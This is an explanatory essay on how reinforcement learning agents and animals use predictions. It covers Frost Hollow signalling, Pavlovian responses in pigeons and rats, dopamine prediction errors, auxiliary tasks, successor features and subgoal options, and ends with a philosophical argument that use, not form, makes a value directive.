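In *Pavlovian Signalling with General Value Functions in Agent-Agent Temporal Decision Making*, Butcher, Brenneis and colleagues (2022) kept the threshold but replaced the fixed response with a signal to a second agent, which had to learn how to respond.

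They tested this in a game called Frost Hollow, in which a player gathers heat and tries to avoid a cold wind. The machine version is a row of seven positions. The player gains 0.5 units of heat per step in a warm area, and 6 units earn one point of reward. If the wind catches the player outside shelter, it loses all its heat. Only the two end positions give shelter, and reaching one from the warm area takes three steps.

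The player has two learning programs. The first, called the co-agent, senses only whether the wind is blowing, though most versions also track the time since the last gust. It learns to predict the wind, and a fixed threshold turns that prediction into a signal of 1 or 0. The second program chooses the player's movements. It receives the signal, the player's position and heat, and whether the wind is blowing, and learns from reward with a variant of Sarsa.

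The researchers tried two GVFs for the co-agent. One has a cumulant of 1 while the wind blows and a discount of 0.9, so its value rises as the wind approaches. The other counts the steps until the wind arrives, so its value falls. In the regular version of the game, eight calm steps alternate with two windy ones, and perfect predictions would produce these signals:

| Steps until the wind | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
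|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum of future wind | 1.91 | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.63 | 2.92 |
| Signal (1 if the sum is above 2.05) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Countdown | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Signal (1 if the countdown is 3 or less) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A high number is the warning in one case and a low number in the other. The thresholds also depend on the player, since one that needed six steps to reach shelter would need an earlier warning from the same prediction.

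Butcher and colleagues also ran two harder versions. In one, each calm period lasted a random number of steps between 5 and 10. In the other, its length drifted by up to one step after each gust. They trained each pair of programs for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each and repeated the training 30 times.

The player could earn reward only with a co-agent. It began to do so after 200 to 600 episodes and was close to its final level by about 600. The best pairs matched or nearly matched a player whose co-agent had direct access to the time of the next gust. The co-agent usually learned accurate predictions in less than one episode, so the player spent most of the training time learning what to do with the signal.

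Without a co-agent, the player had no way to tell how long the calm had lasted, so its failure is not surprising. A player with its own clock might have succeeded alone. The comparison shows that the signal supplied the missing information, but not that splitting the work between two programs is better than having one do both jobs.

One co-agent had no clock, only a single constant feature. Like the single-feature touch prediction in Minecraft, its estimate changed only because learning kept changing its weights. Its countdown rose as the wind approached, when it should have fallen. With a step size of 0.1, the player still earned about as much as it did with the other co-agents. If the countdown climbs past 3 before the wind arrives, the signal switches off instead of on, and a player that learns from reward can learn to leave then. A fixed rule of running for shelter whenever the signal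 is 1 would have sent the player away at the wrong times.

With a step size of 0.01, the same co-agent was much less useful. The player earned almost nothing using its countdown. Using its discounted sum, the player earned about 30 of a possible 50 points per episode when the gusts were regular, and almost none in the other two versions.

### A human player

In the virtual-reality version, a person wearing a headset walked around a 3-by-2-metre area. He gathered heat by standing in a small circle in the middle and sheltered at the edges from gusts that came roughly 20 seconds apart. A handheld controller vibrated to pass on the co-agent's signal.

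Because of COVID-19 restrictions, the only participant was a member of the research team, a man aged 40. He completed ten sessions of nine five-minute trials, each with one of two co-agents or none. The researchers put the trials in random order, hid the design from him and did not involve him in the analysis.

In one trial with regular gusts, the co-agent gave a useful warning from the second gust onwards, and the participant wasted less and less time outside the warm circle. In another with irregular gusts, the first useful warning came at the fourth gust, and several later warnings were unreliable. The wind caught the participant several times. By the eleventh gust he had gone back to his own sense of timing and was leaving before the signal came, so he lost time but stayed safe.

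The participant could stop relying on a poor signal, whereas a robot with a fixed response would have kept responding to it. He also relied more on the co-agent with the coarser clock, because it tended to warn him earlier. The only participant was a member of the team, so these results are more a demonstration than evidence about people in general.

### Responses that cost an animal its food

Animals cannot always disregard a prediction, as the participant can. *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) discusses cases in which responding to a prediction of food makes an animal less likely to get the food.

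If a key lights up shortly before food arrives, pigeons start pecking the key, even though the food arrives whether they peck or not. In 1969, Williams and Williams changed the procedure so that pecking the lit key cancelled the food. The pigeons pecked less often but did not stop, so they missed food they would have received if they had not pecked.

Breland and Breland (1961) reported that animals trained to drop an object down a chute for food later had trouble letting go of the object. Hershberger (1986) placed chicks where they could reach food only by running away from it, and the chicks could not learn to do so. In both cases, the animals approached or held on to food, or something that predicted food, as they usually should.

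An agent that only compared action values would quickly learn to hold back, because pecking leads to no food and has the value 0, while holding back has the value 1. To model the pigeons' pecking, Dayan and colleagues add a second influence to an ordinary Q-learning agent. The simulated pigeon also learns v, the average reward it gets when the key lights up, and v increases its tendency to peck regardless of what pecking leads to. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this influence relative to the action values.

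Once learning has settled, the probability p of holding back satisfies

p = σ( μ [ (1 − ω) − ωp ] )

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. The parameter μ sets how closely the choice follows the stronger tendency. The pigeon gets food exactly when it holds back, so v equals p, which is why p appears on both sides.

With μ = 5, a pigeon with no Pavlovian influence (ω = 0) refrains from pecking more than 99% of the time. This falls to about 95% at ω = 0.2 and under 40% at ω = 0.8. Pecking never takes over completely, because a pigeon that always pecked would get no food, v would fall to 0, and the urge to peck would disappear.

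The quantity v is an ordinary, accurate prediction of reward, yet it reduces the reward because it triggers pecking. Dayan and colleagues note that if the pigeon's innate response were to withhold pecking, the same prediction would help it learn the right behaviour faster. They chose the model's weights to illustrate the effect, so the model shows how such behaviour could arise but does not establish that pigeons work this way.

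Dayan and colleagues think that both influences on the pigeon can serve the same goal but differ in the actions available to them. The Pavlovian one has little more than approach and withdrawal. They mention Köhler's observation that a dog facing food behind a fence will run around the fence if released far enough away. If released close to the fence, it runs straight towards the food and fails to reach it. Approaching food directly works so often that evolution may have given this response a high weight, even though it sometimes fails.

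### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The pigeon's innate response to a prediction of food is always to approach. But in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) found that the response to a cue can reverse overnight, without any new experience of what the cue predicts.

Researchers trained 12 rats with levers that slid out of the walls of a chamber, each with its own sound. One lever came before a squirt of sugar solution into the rat's mouth. Another came before a squirt of salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater. A third predicted nothing. The squirts came regardless of what the rats did. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

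The researchers then injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of a severe lack of sodium, which these rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. Their behaviour toward the other two levers did not change.

Later that day, the rats also responded to the salt solution itself as if it tasted good. But when they first approached the lever, they had only ever found the solution disgusting. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the concentrated solution in the meantime. The rats never gained anything by nibbling the lever, since the metal was not salty and pressing it did not produce salt.

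Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that temporal-difference learning of value alone cannot explain this result. Such learning would have given the salt lever a negative value, which could rise only after the rats had tasted the solution and found it pleasant. They conclude that the rats had learned that the lever predicted saltiness and worked out its present value from the state of their bodies. They call this model-based learning because it uses knowledge of what will happen, not just a stored total of how good past outcomes were.

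Suppose the salt lever and another lever that predicts an electric shock both have a stored value of −2. A lack of sodium should make the salt lever attractive and leave the shock lever repellent, but the stored values are not enough to produce this difference because they are identical.

The same difficulty affects an earlier model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. The model adjusts a cue's learned value by a factor, κ, that depends on the state of the body. One version adds the logarithm of κ, so a learned value of −2 becomes 2 if that logarithm is 4. Dayan and Berridge accept that this describes the change, but point out that the rat has to know which outcome a lever predicts before it can apply the right κ.

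A GVF could supply the missing knowledge. If its cumulant is saltiness, its prediction after the salt lever appears might be 1, whatever the state of the rat's body. A separate number could represent the worth of saltiness, at −2 normally and 2 when the rat lacks sodium. Multiplying the two reverses the salt lever's value without any relearning, and the shock lever is unaffected because its saltiness prediction is 0. *Reward Bases* presents a similar model, which learns separate values for different kinds of reward and weights them by the body's needs. The model reproduces the rats' sudden change of behaviour, which suggests that they need not have imagined the taste of salt or simulated a sequence of future events.

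### How far the salt result separates prediction from wanting

Berridge's research group had already proposed that reward has separable components. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) distinguishes learning, which includes predictive associations, from "liking", the pleasure of a reward, and "wanting", the motivational pull of a reward or its cue. The salt experiment fits this division well, because the lever's motivational pull reversed while what the rats had learned about it stayed the same.

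The experiment's greatest strength is that the rats' state was new to them, so they could not have remembered enjoying concentrated salt. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a metal lever can be attractive, but that would not explain why the salt lever became attractive and the third lever did not.

However, the result does not show that rats can combine any prediction with any need. Animals need sodium, and they may have evolved a specific link between predicted saltiness, low sodium and approach. Dayan and Berridge mention an earlier experiment in which rats without a neocortex could still change their response to a salt cue when they needed sodium, so a fairly simple mechanism may be enough. The response would then be as fixed as a dog's salivation but depend on two inputs instead of one.

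The evidence is also less clear when rats must act to get salt. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats that newly lacked sodium did not perform actions that had previously produced salt until they had tasted salt while lacking sodium. In other experiments, rats did press more on a lever distinctively paired with salt. Dayan and Berridge consider two explanations. Learning about cues and learning about actions may use different kinds of prediction. Alternatively, both may draw on the same knowledge, but the rats may be less certain what their actions will produce and so fall back on habit.

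Separating what a rat predicts from what it wants explains its response to the salt lever better than a single stored value does. But a single stored value may still better explain habits, which persist after their outcome has lost its value.

### Dopamine and errors about things other than reward

Robinson and Berridge also measured a protein that marks recently active neurons in the brains of a separate group of rats. When the salt lever appeared while the rats lacked sodium, activity rose by more than 450% in the part of the midbrain that contains dopamine neurons. According to Dayan and Berridge, the lack of sodium alone produced no significant rise there. The researchers did not measure dopamine itself, so the result only suggests that dopamine was involved.

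On the standard account, dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error. They fire more when reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, much like a temporal-difference error. But Dayan and Berridge cite experiments in which raising dopamine levels immediately made a cue more attractive than the animal had learned it to be. The same signal might therefore both correct predictions and motivate behaviour.

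To learn to predict neutral events, as the Critterbot did when nexting, a brain also needs error signals for those events. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports such signals in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The researchers recorded dopamine while animals learned that one neutral cue came before another. The animals learned to associate a cue with reward only later. Dopamine responses in two parts of the striatum reflected errors in predicting the neutral cues, and the researchers could distinguish these responses from reactions to novel or striking stimuli.

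The same recording sites later showed the usual reward errors, so a change in dopamine there does not by itself mean that reward was better or worse than expected.

Earlier experiments had shown that manipulating dopamine could produce or prevent this kind of learning about neutral cues. But dopamine could have had these effects without carrying any error, either because learning in general requires it or because it affects attention. The recordings make both explanations less likely because the dopamine signal varied with the error. Recordings alone can't show that the signal causes the learning, so that conclusion also depends on the earlier manipulations.

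*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) reports evidence that dopamine also signals errors in predicting an animal's own actions. Mice had to respond differently to different sounds, and dopamine in the tail of the striatum reflected the difference between the action a mouse took and the action predicted from its past behaviour. If a mouse nearly always goes left after a high tone, going left again produces a small error, and going right produces a large one.

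By manipulating this signal, the researchers found that it strengthened whatever link between sound and action the mouse repeated, whether or not the action was rewarded. The mice could not learn from this signal alone which action earned reward, but combined with reward errors, it helped turn a rewarded response into a stable habit. A prediction of one's own action, unlike a prediction of saltiness, can therefore influence behaviour directly by making a repeated action more likely.

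Researchers disagree about whether dopamine signals a prediction error. *The phantastic organ*, a review of theories that treat the brain as a prediction system, favours the view that dopamine encodes confidence in a plan. An unexpected reward raises this confidence and an unexpected disappointment lowers it, so the two accounts predict the same dopamine response in many experiments. They can differ when an animal receives information that helps it choose but brings no reward. The confidence account predicts a dopamine response to such information, while an account limited to reward errors does not necessarily predict one.

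Evidence of a response to unrewarded information therefore counts against a pure reward error, but does not show what should replace that explanation. The errors about neutral cues are harder to explain as confidence in a plan if the cues gave the animals no choice to make. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) reports that researchers generally agree that prediction errors drive learning, but still disagree about how the brain computes them and what kinds of information they cover.

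## Predictions inside a reward-seeking agent: inputs, auxiliary tasks and successor features

In Frost Hollow, the player received the wind prediction only as a signal of 1 or 0. A reward-seeking agent can also use full numerical predictions. It can give them to its policy as inputs, learn them only to improve its features, or combine them into an action value. The agent's preferences enter at a different point in each case.

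### Steering by predictions

Graves, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Learning predictive representations in autonomous driving to improve deep reinforcement learning*, built a lane-following agent around predictive questions. Their example is a driver approaching a bend, who might ask, "if I keep going straight, will I drive off the road?" The agent's neural network takes in camera images and predicts how far the vehicle will be from the centre of its lane and the angle it will make with the road. In simulation, it made both predictions at five time scales, the longest about three seconds, so together the predictions outlined how the road curved ahead.

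The policy receives the predictions, the vehicle's speed and its own last action, but not the image. It outputs a steering angle and a speed.

The target policy for these predictions is to keep doing roughly what the vehicle has just done. Graves and colleagues explain that it can't be the driving policy itself, because a perfect driver stays in the centre of the lane and the correct prediction of distance from the centre would be 0 on every road. A policy that received only zeros could not tell a bend from a straight. The predicted result of holding the wheel still differs between the two, so it can be used to decide when to steer.

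Learning about this target policy from human driving requires the ratio ρ, which depends on the unknown probability that the driver takes each action. The researchers estimated this probability by training a classifier to distinguish recorded actions from uniformly random ones. If the classifier gives an action an 80% chance of coming from the driver, the driver is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely to take it as the random rule is.

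The agent learned to drive from a reward that rises with speed and is highest when the vehicle is centred and points along the road. (The published formula adds the distance from the centre, which would reward drifting. Subtracting it fits the results better, since a robot that kept leaving its lane scored below zero.)

In the TORCS racing simulator, the researchers trained agents on 34 tracks and tested them on six others. The learned agents could complete only three of the six. On those three, the agent with five time scales drove better than the other learned agents and nearly as well as a conventional steering controller. Agents with one time scale drove well at first, but their learning later became unstable.

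One comparison agent received the images and the vehicle's exact lane position and road angle, but still did worse on many of the test roads, so knowing the vehicle's current position doesn't fully explain the result. However, learning from raw images also made this agent harder to train, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of prediction.

The researchers then trained a small wheeled robot, the Jackal, entirely from recorded data. Half of the 10 million updates trained the predictions and half trained the policy. The table gives the reward per second on test roads at a target speed of 0.4 metres per second. A dash means the main results do not include that number.

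| Road and direction | Policy using predictions | Policy using images | Conventional controller | Policy using predictions, damaged markings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, anticlockwise | 2.68 | 1.26 | 0.97 | 2.74 |
| Rectangle, clockwise | 2.29 | −0.13 | – | – |
| Oval, anticlockwise | 2.40 | – | 0.89 | 2.07 |
| Many turns, anticlockwise | 2.35 | – | 0.72 | 2.11 |

The conventional controller used a map and a laser scanner, but it was difficult to tune at this speed, and the gap narrowed at 0.25 metres per second. The image policy is the more informative comparison because it learned from the same recordings. However, the prediction network had a richer training signal, because it learned from the lane position and road angle separately, while the image policy learned from a reward that combined them into one number.

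The agent's preference for staying in its lane comes from the reward, which shapes the policy in the second half of training. The predictions contain nothing that makes leaving the lane bad. A designer could use the same prediction network to train a new policy that leaves the road as fast as possible.

### Predictions that only improve the features

An auxiliary task is an extra task that a network learns alongside its main one so that the layers they share develop better features. The agent need never use the auxiliary task's outputs. This approach entered deep reinforcement learning largely through *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016), which describes an agent called UNREAL.

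UNREAL is an actor-critic agent that plays video games from the pixels on the screen. Its network also learns three other things:

- For pixel control, the network divides the image into a grid and learns, for each cell, how much the agent could make the pixels there change. This is Q-learning with pixel change as the cumulant, so each cell has what Horde would call a control demon.
- For reward prediction, the network sees three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Rewards are rare in many games, so the researchers chose the training examples to make half of them contain one.
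- For value replay, the critic trains again on recent experience.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on all the tasks:

L = L(actor-critic) + λ₁L(value replay) + λ₂L(pixel control) + λ₃L(reward prediction)

An auxiliary task can help train the shared layers before the agent has found any reward. Suppose these layers compute a single feature, h = kx, where x is 1 when a doorway is in view and k starts at 0. Without any reward, the main task leaves k at 0. Walking through a doorway changes the picture by 1, but an auxiliary output equal to h predicts a change of 0. The error is 1, so with a step size of 0.5, k rises to 0.5. The policy can now respond to doorways when the agent finds a reward behind one. Deleting the auxiliary output later would not change the policy's behavior.

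Jaderberg and colleagues made their agent learn to control the pixels, not just reproduce them, because learning control teaches skills that would help with other goals. They imagine a baby that wants to see as much red as possible. It has to learn to pick up red objects, move towards them, and cry until its parents bring one. It would need none of these skills if it only learned to reproduce the redness of what it saw.

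In a set of three-dimensional mazes, UNREAL averaged 87% of an expert human's score, compared with 54% for the same agent without auxiliary tasks. It also learned about ten times as fast. It did better than a version of the basic agent that learned to reconstruct its images, so the choice of extra task matters. Horde's demons did not share weights, so they could not improve one another's features.

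UNREAL learns pixel-control policies for changing each part of the picture, but it never follows them. It acts on a policy trained on the game's reward. Pixel control may still affect that policy through the layers they share. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) raises the possibility that weighting pixel control too heavily would fill these layers with features related to flickering or unpredictable scenes, and that the agent might then seek out such scenes. A policy can respond only to what its features represent, so an auxiliary task can make some behaviours easier to learn than others even though the agent gets no reward for the task.

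### Agents that choose their own questions

Jaderberg and colleagues chose the auxiliary tasks by hand. In 2019, Veeriah and colleagues introduced a method that learns the tasks instead. A second network, called the question network, produces the cumulants and discounts, and the main network learns the corresponding predictions together with its policy.

*Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (Orra, Choudhary and Thakur, 2026) applies this method to an agent that buys and sells shares. During training, the question network receives a short stretch of future market data and produces a cumulant and a discount for each question. The main network then takes several learning steps to reduce both its trading loss and its errors on the questions. Finally, the method calculates how slightly different questions would have changed the trading loss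 after those steps, and adjusts the question network toward questions that would have lowered it.

The researchers trained the agent on share prices from 2010 to 2023 and tested it on the following 15 months. On 30 large American companies, the agent earned 21.8% a year on average over five training runs. The same learning algorithm without auxiliary questions earned 15.7%, and buying and holding the shares earned 12.9%. On 30 British companies, the agent earned 19.2%, compared with 13.0% for the algorithm without auxiliary questions.

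The gain over the plain algorithm is large compared with the variation between runs. But all the runs used the same 15 months, so they don't show how the agent would do in a different market. The simulation also assumed that the agent could always trade at the closing price and that its trades never moved that price.

Other agents also use predictions as inputs, as the driving agent did, but they choose the questions themselves instead of relying on people. In *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels*, one part of the question network separates an image into objects, and another produces a cumulant for each object. The main network then combines the resulting predictions with its other features to choose actions.

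*Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (Modayil and Abbas, 2023) describes an agent that forms questions related to reward from its own experience and uses the answers as features. The researchers tested it on many small problems joined into one. Every action affected all the problems at once, and each problem gave reward only while a particular signal was on. The researchers shuffled the signals so that their order did not show which ones belonged together. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of small problems, but the experience the agent needed grew only in proportion to the number of signals. The agent reliably beat a conventional deep learning agent. The researchers had designed the problems to contain regularities that an agent could find this way. It is less clear how often real data contain them.

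In all these systems, reward influences both what the agent learns to predict and how it acts. But the agent can predict a cumulant without trying to increase it. For example, a trading agent might learn to predict how much prices will swing because the prediction helps it avoid large swings.

### Building an action value out of predictions

A third kind of agent calculates its action values directly from predictions about other signals. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to do this when the reward is a weighted sum of features of each step:

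r = φ · w

Here φ is a list of features, such as the food and water the agent gets on that step, and w is a list of weights. These features are signals to add up, so they serve as cumulants and not as inputs to the learner. With subscripts for time steps, the action value of a policy becomes:

Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

= E[ φ₁ · w + γφ₂ · w + γ²φ₃ · w + … ]

= E[ φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + … ] · w

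= ψ(s, a) · w

The weights are the same at every step, so we can move them outside the average. The remaining average, ψ, is the list of successor features. Each entry is a GVF that predicts the discounted sum of one feature, and the agent can learn it with temporal-difference learning. Successor features extend Dayan's successor representation to features of any kind.

Suppose an animal can choose between two actions. For the first, ψ is (0.9, 0.1), so it leads to much food and little water. For the second, ψ is (0.2, 0.8). The animal takes the action with the higher value.

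| Weights for food and water | Value of the first action | Value of the second action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.2 | First |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.8 | Second |
| (−1, 0) | −0.9 | −0.2 | Second |

The four predictions are the same in every row, so a hungry animal, a thirsty one and one that is sick of food can all use them. With these predictions, the animal takes the first action whenever its weight for food is higher than its weight for water. So if an animal takes the second action, we can't tell from that choice alone whether it wants water or is avoiding food.

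Barreto and colleagues also give the example of a hungry or thirsty animal, and suggest that w can represent what the animal prefers at a given moment. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) likewise describes each weight as indicating a preference for a feature. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review of such methods in AI and neuroscience, describes an agent that looks up its stored predictions and combines them with its current task to choose an action.

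Barreto and colleagues note that a weight can also reflect how available something is, so w sometimes describes the world as well as directing action. Suppose the animal values food and water equally, and the second feature counts visits to a water dish. If the dish is full only half the time, the right weights are (1, 0.5). The first action is then worth 0.95 and the second 0.6, so the animal chooses the first. If the dish were always full, the weights would be (1, 1) and the two actions would tie. How often the dish is full therefore affects the animal's choice, even though it likes water equally in both cases.

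An agent can also learn w by recording which features came with reward and fitting the weights to that data. If the weights predict the wrong reward, the agent corrects them as it would any other forecast. Weights learned this way describe what earns reward, and the agent's preference for reward comes from taking the action with the highest total. If an agent with weights of (1, 0) took the action with the lowest total instead, it would choose the second action, as would an agent with weights of (−1, 0) that took the highest.

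### Combining what several policies would achieve

Changing w immediately gives the correct value of an old policy under a new reward, but it doesn't give the best policy for that reward, because ψ is still computed for an agent that follows the old policy after its first action.

Barreto and colleagues partly overcome this by keeping successor features for several policies. For each action, the agent calculates the value under every policy it knows, keeps the highest, and then takes the action for which this number is largest:

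π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

This is generalised policy improvement. If the estimates are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the collection, from any starting state. The ordinary policy improvement theorem is the special case where the collection contains only one policy.

Suppose an animal stands at a fork. The left path leads to a room with three dishes: one with 1 unit of food, one with 1 unit of water, and one with 0.8 units of each. The right path leads to a single dish with 0.6 units of each. The animal can empty only one dish, and future rewards are not discounted. It already knows the best policy for food (go left and take the food-only dish) and the best policy for water (go left and take the water-only dish). Now it wants food and water equally, so its weights are (1, 1).

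| Action at the fork | ψ under the food policy | ψ under the water policy | Highest value with weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Right | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 |

The animal goes right and gets 1.2, which is better than the 1 it would get by following either old policy. It could have got 1.6 by going left and taking the mixed dish, but neither old policy ever takes that dish, so the predictions at the fork don't include it. If someone put the animal in the left room, it would choose the mixed dish at once, because an action value assumes the action is taken now, even if the policy would not choose it. To learn that going left is worth 1.6, the animal needs successor features for a policy that takes the mixed dish.

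Errors in the predictions also weaken the guarantee. If every action value is within ε of the truth, the new policy may do worse than the best old one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With a discount of 0.9 and errors of at most 0.05, the loss could be as large as 1, which is as much as either of the old policies earns in the example. Actual losses can be much smaller. In experiments on a series of navigation tasks and a simulated robotic arm, Barreto and colleagues found that their method did significantly better than the alternatives they tried.

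The features must also cover what the agent comes to want. If they count only food and water, no weights can make the animal look for shade. Barreto and colleagues point out that the formula can represent any reward if the reward itself is one of the features. This helps only if the designer knows the reward in advance. A later paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), shows that some guarantees are possible even when the features can't express the new reward exactly.

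Successor features also depend on the environment. If someone blocks the path to the food, the weights can stay the same, but the agent has to relearn ψ. Carvalho and colleagues describe this as a drawback of storing predictions in advance. An agent with a full model of the world can work out almost any prediction, given enough computing time, while stored predictions are quick to use but cover only a few questions.

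More recent methods learn many policies at once, one for each possible set of weights, so that an agent can take on a new task without practice. Jeen (2024) found in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that these methods can fail when they learn from limited recorded data. In one test, an agent had to reach two goals in a maze after learning from data with every leftward move removed. A standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves and reached neither goal, while a version that lowered its value estimates for actions absent from the data reached both.

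Those overestimates affected every task because the tasks shared the inaccurate predictions. An agent may therefore choose poor actions for a new goal even when its weights represent that goal correctly.

### Turning a feature into a subgoal

With successor features, the goal changes while the predictions stay fixed. An agent can also take a feature it already uses to estimate value and learn an option that brings that feature about. An option is a way of behaving with its own stopping rule, such as "walk to the hallway, then stop."

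One way to create an option is to drop the original reward and penalize every step until a chosen feature appears, so that the agent learns the shortest path to it. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) keeps the original reward and adds a bonus for stopping where the feature is high. In GVF terms, the cumulant is still the reward, and the bonus is part of the terminal cumulant. These two functions define the subtask, and the agent must find the policy and stopping rule that maximize value.

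The agent estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of its features. For the subtask, it replaces the weight of the chosen feature with a higher one, called the bonus weight. The value of stopping in a state is then:

z = estimated value of the state + (bonus weight − usual weight) × feature

Sutton and colleagues suggest setting the bonus weight to one of the highest values the feature's usual weight has had. The agent then prepares a way to reach the feature for when doing so is worthwhile. If the weight never changes, the agent has little use for such an option, since it can learn once and for all what the feature is worth.

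They illustrate the method with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal in the other. Each step in an area between the start and the hallway gives a reward of -1. An agent that learns the shortest path to the hallway walks through this area, while one that keeps the original reward goes around it.

A large enough bonus can make the agent behave almost as if the original reward did not exist. Suppose the detour takes 12 steps and the shortcut takes 8, three of them penalized. With a discount of 0.99 and a stopping value of 1 at the hallway, the detour is worth about 0.90 and the shortcut about −2.0, so the agent takes the detour. With a stopping value of 100, the detour is worth about 89.5 and the shortcut about 90.3, so the agent accepts the penalties to arrive sooner. In the experiment, the agent likewise took the detour with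 a bonus weight of 1 and the shortest path with a weight of 100.

The agent then planned with its options. For each option, it learned a model that predicts how much reward the agent will collect on the way and where the option will stop. These predictions are GVFs. In the two rooms, planning was much faster with the reward-respecting option than with single moves alone, but slower with the shortest-path option.

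In a larger test with four rooms and unreliable movement, the reward-respecting options again gave the fastest progress, ahead of shortest-path options and options created in two other ways. Planning with single moves started slowly but finished slightly ahead of all of them. This ranking is based on the agent's own estimate of its starting position's value, which can be too high. The experiments show that hallways can be useful subgoals, but the researchers chose them by hand, so the results don't show that an agent can pick good subgoals for itself.

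The preference for the hallway comes from the bonus and the search for a policy that maximises the total. Before that, the hallway feature was only one input to the value estimate. Even after learning the option, the agent need not use it, because the planner compares it with the other available moves by the original reward and chooses another move if that is worth more.

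## The argument that use, and not form, makes a value directive

The hallway feature became a goal, and the light-seeking demon's values began to steer the robot, only when a system used them in a new way. These cases suggest that whether a value directs behaviour depends on how a system uses it, not on its mathematical form.

Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, asks a very similar question about representations in general: what determines whether a representation instructs its user to perform an action or only describes the action as having a certain value? The argument below answers this question for value functions. It is a reconstruction that combines points from reinforcement learning and philosophy.

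### The premises and the two conclusions

1. Ordinary action values and GVFs have the same form, that of an expected return.
2. Some GVFs only describe.
3. If this form were enough to make a number directive, every GVF would direct.

It follows that the form is not enough. A fourth premise leads to a stronger conclusion:

4. When a value does direct, what distinguishes it from values that don't is how the system uses it.

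If so, a value becomes directive through its use.

One counterexample, such as White's bump prediction, is enough to establish the first conclusion. That prediction had no influence on the robot's movements while a person was driving it. The conclusion doesn't depend on all of premise 2, since a philosopher who thinks an unread number describes nothing can still agree that it doesn't direct action.

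The second conclusion, that use makes a value directive, needs much more support. Showing that form is not sufficient doesn't identify what else is needed. It could be the value's use, but it could also be the cumulant, the target policy, or how the value came about. Showing that it is use would require changing the use and keeping everything else the same.

The tests of the eight sensor demons come close to doing this, since only the rule that chose the actions changed when a demon took control. But they show a change in behaviour, which is not quite the same as a change in what the values represent. Someone who thinks the magnetometer demon's values were already instructions to turn toward the strongest reading can say that the robot just started following them when the demon took control.

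### Goals in the way an agent divides up its world

Premise 2 assumes that a system can describe its situation without already having preferences about it. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question this in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. They propose that an agent's goal shapes the categories it uses to describe the world, so description and preference develop together.

Suppose someone can walk to the park by six routes. If they care only about getting there, all six routes belong to one category. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes fall into two categories, those that pass a café and those that don't. Amir and colleagues call such categories telic states, from the Greek word for purpose. Formally, a goal is a preference ordering over probability distributions of experiences, and a telic state is a set of distributions that the ordering ranks equally. They take the idea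 from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that we group different objects as cups because they serve the same purpose.

Categories that suit one goal may limit what an agent can predict. Suppose two of the six routes pass the café, and the walker chooses among the six at random. With a single category for all the routes, the best forecast of passing the café is one third, whichever route the walker takes. That is right on average, but it doesn't help someone who wants coffee choose a route. A GVF's features can therefore reflect a goal even if its cumulant is unrelated to it.

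*Locating values in the space of possibilities* makes the related suggestion that an account of what people value may not fully explain rational action unless it includes how they divide up the possibilities.

However, we can tell from the categories only that the café matters to the walker, not whether the walker will visit or avoid it. Someone trying to give up coffee needs the same two categories as someone who wants a cup. This holds for any preference ordering, because reversing it leaves every tie in place. To know which way the walker will go, we also need the ordering, which is the goal by Amir and colleagues' own definition.

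Premise 2 also requires only that some GVFs merely describe. The nexting robot made all its predictions from features that the researchers had fixed beforehand. The researchers had purposes in choosing those features, but the robot did not prefer one reading over another. Amir and colleagues focus mainly on agents that do have goals. They predict that brain areas usually thought to encode either situations or values encode the two jointly, though they call this speculative. If they are right, pure descriptions may be rare in animals, but the robot is still a counterexample to the claim that form alone makes a value directive.

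### When the signal is reward

An opponent could agree that a prediction of light doesn't direct action but argue that reward is a special signal, because a prediction of reward measures an action by the agent's own standard. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, point out that two agents in the same physical world can have different reward functions, neither of which is more accurate. They argue that reinforcement learning uses goal-directed representations, whose success depends on maximising reward and not on matching the world.

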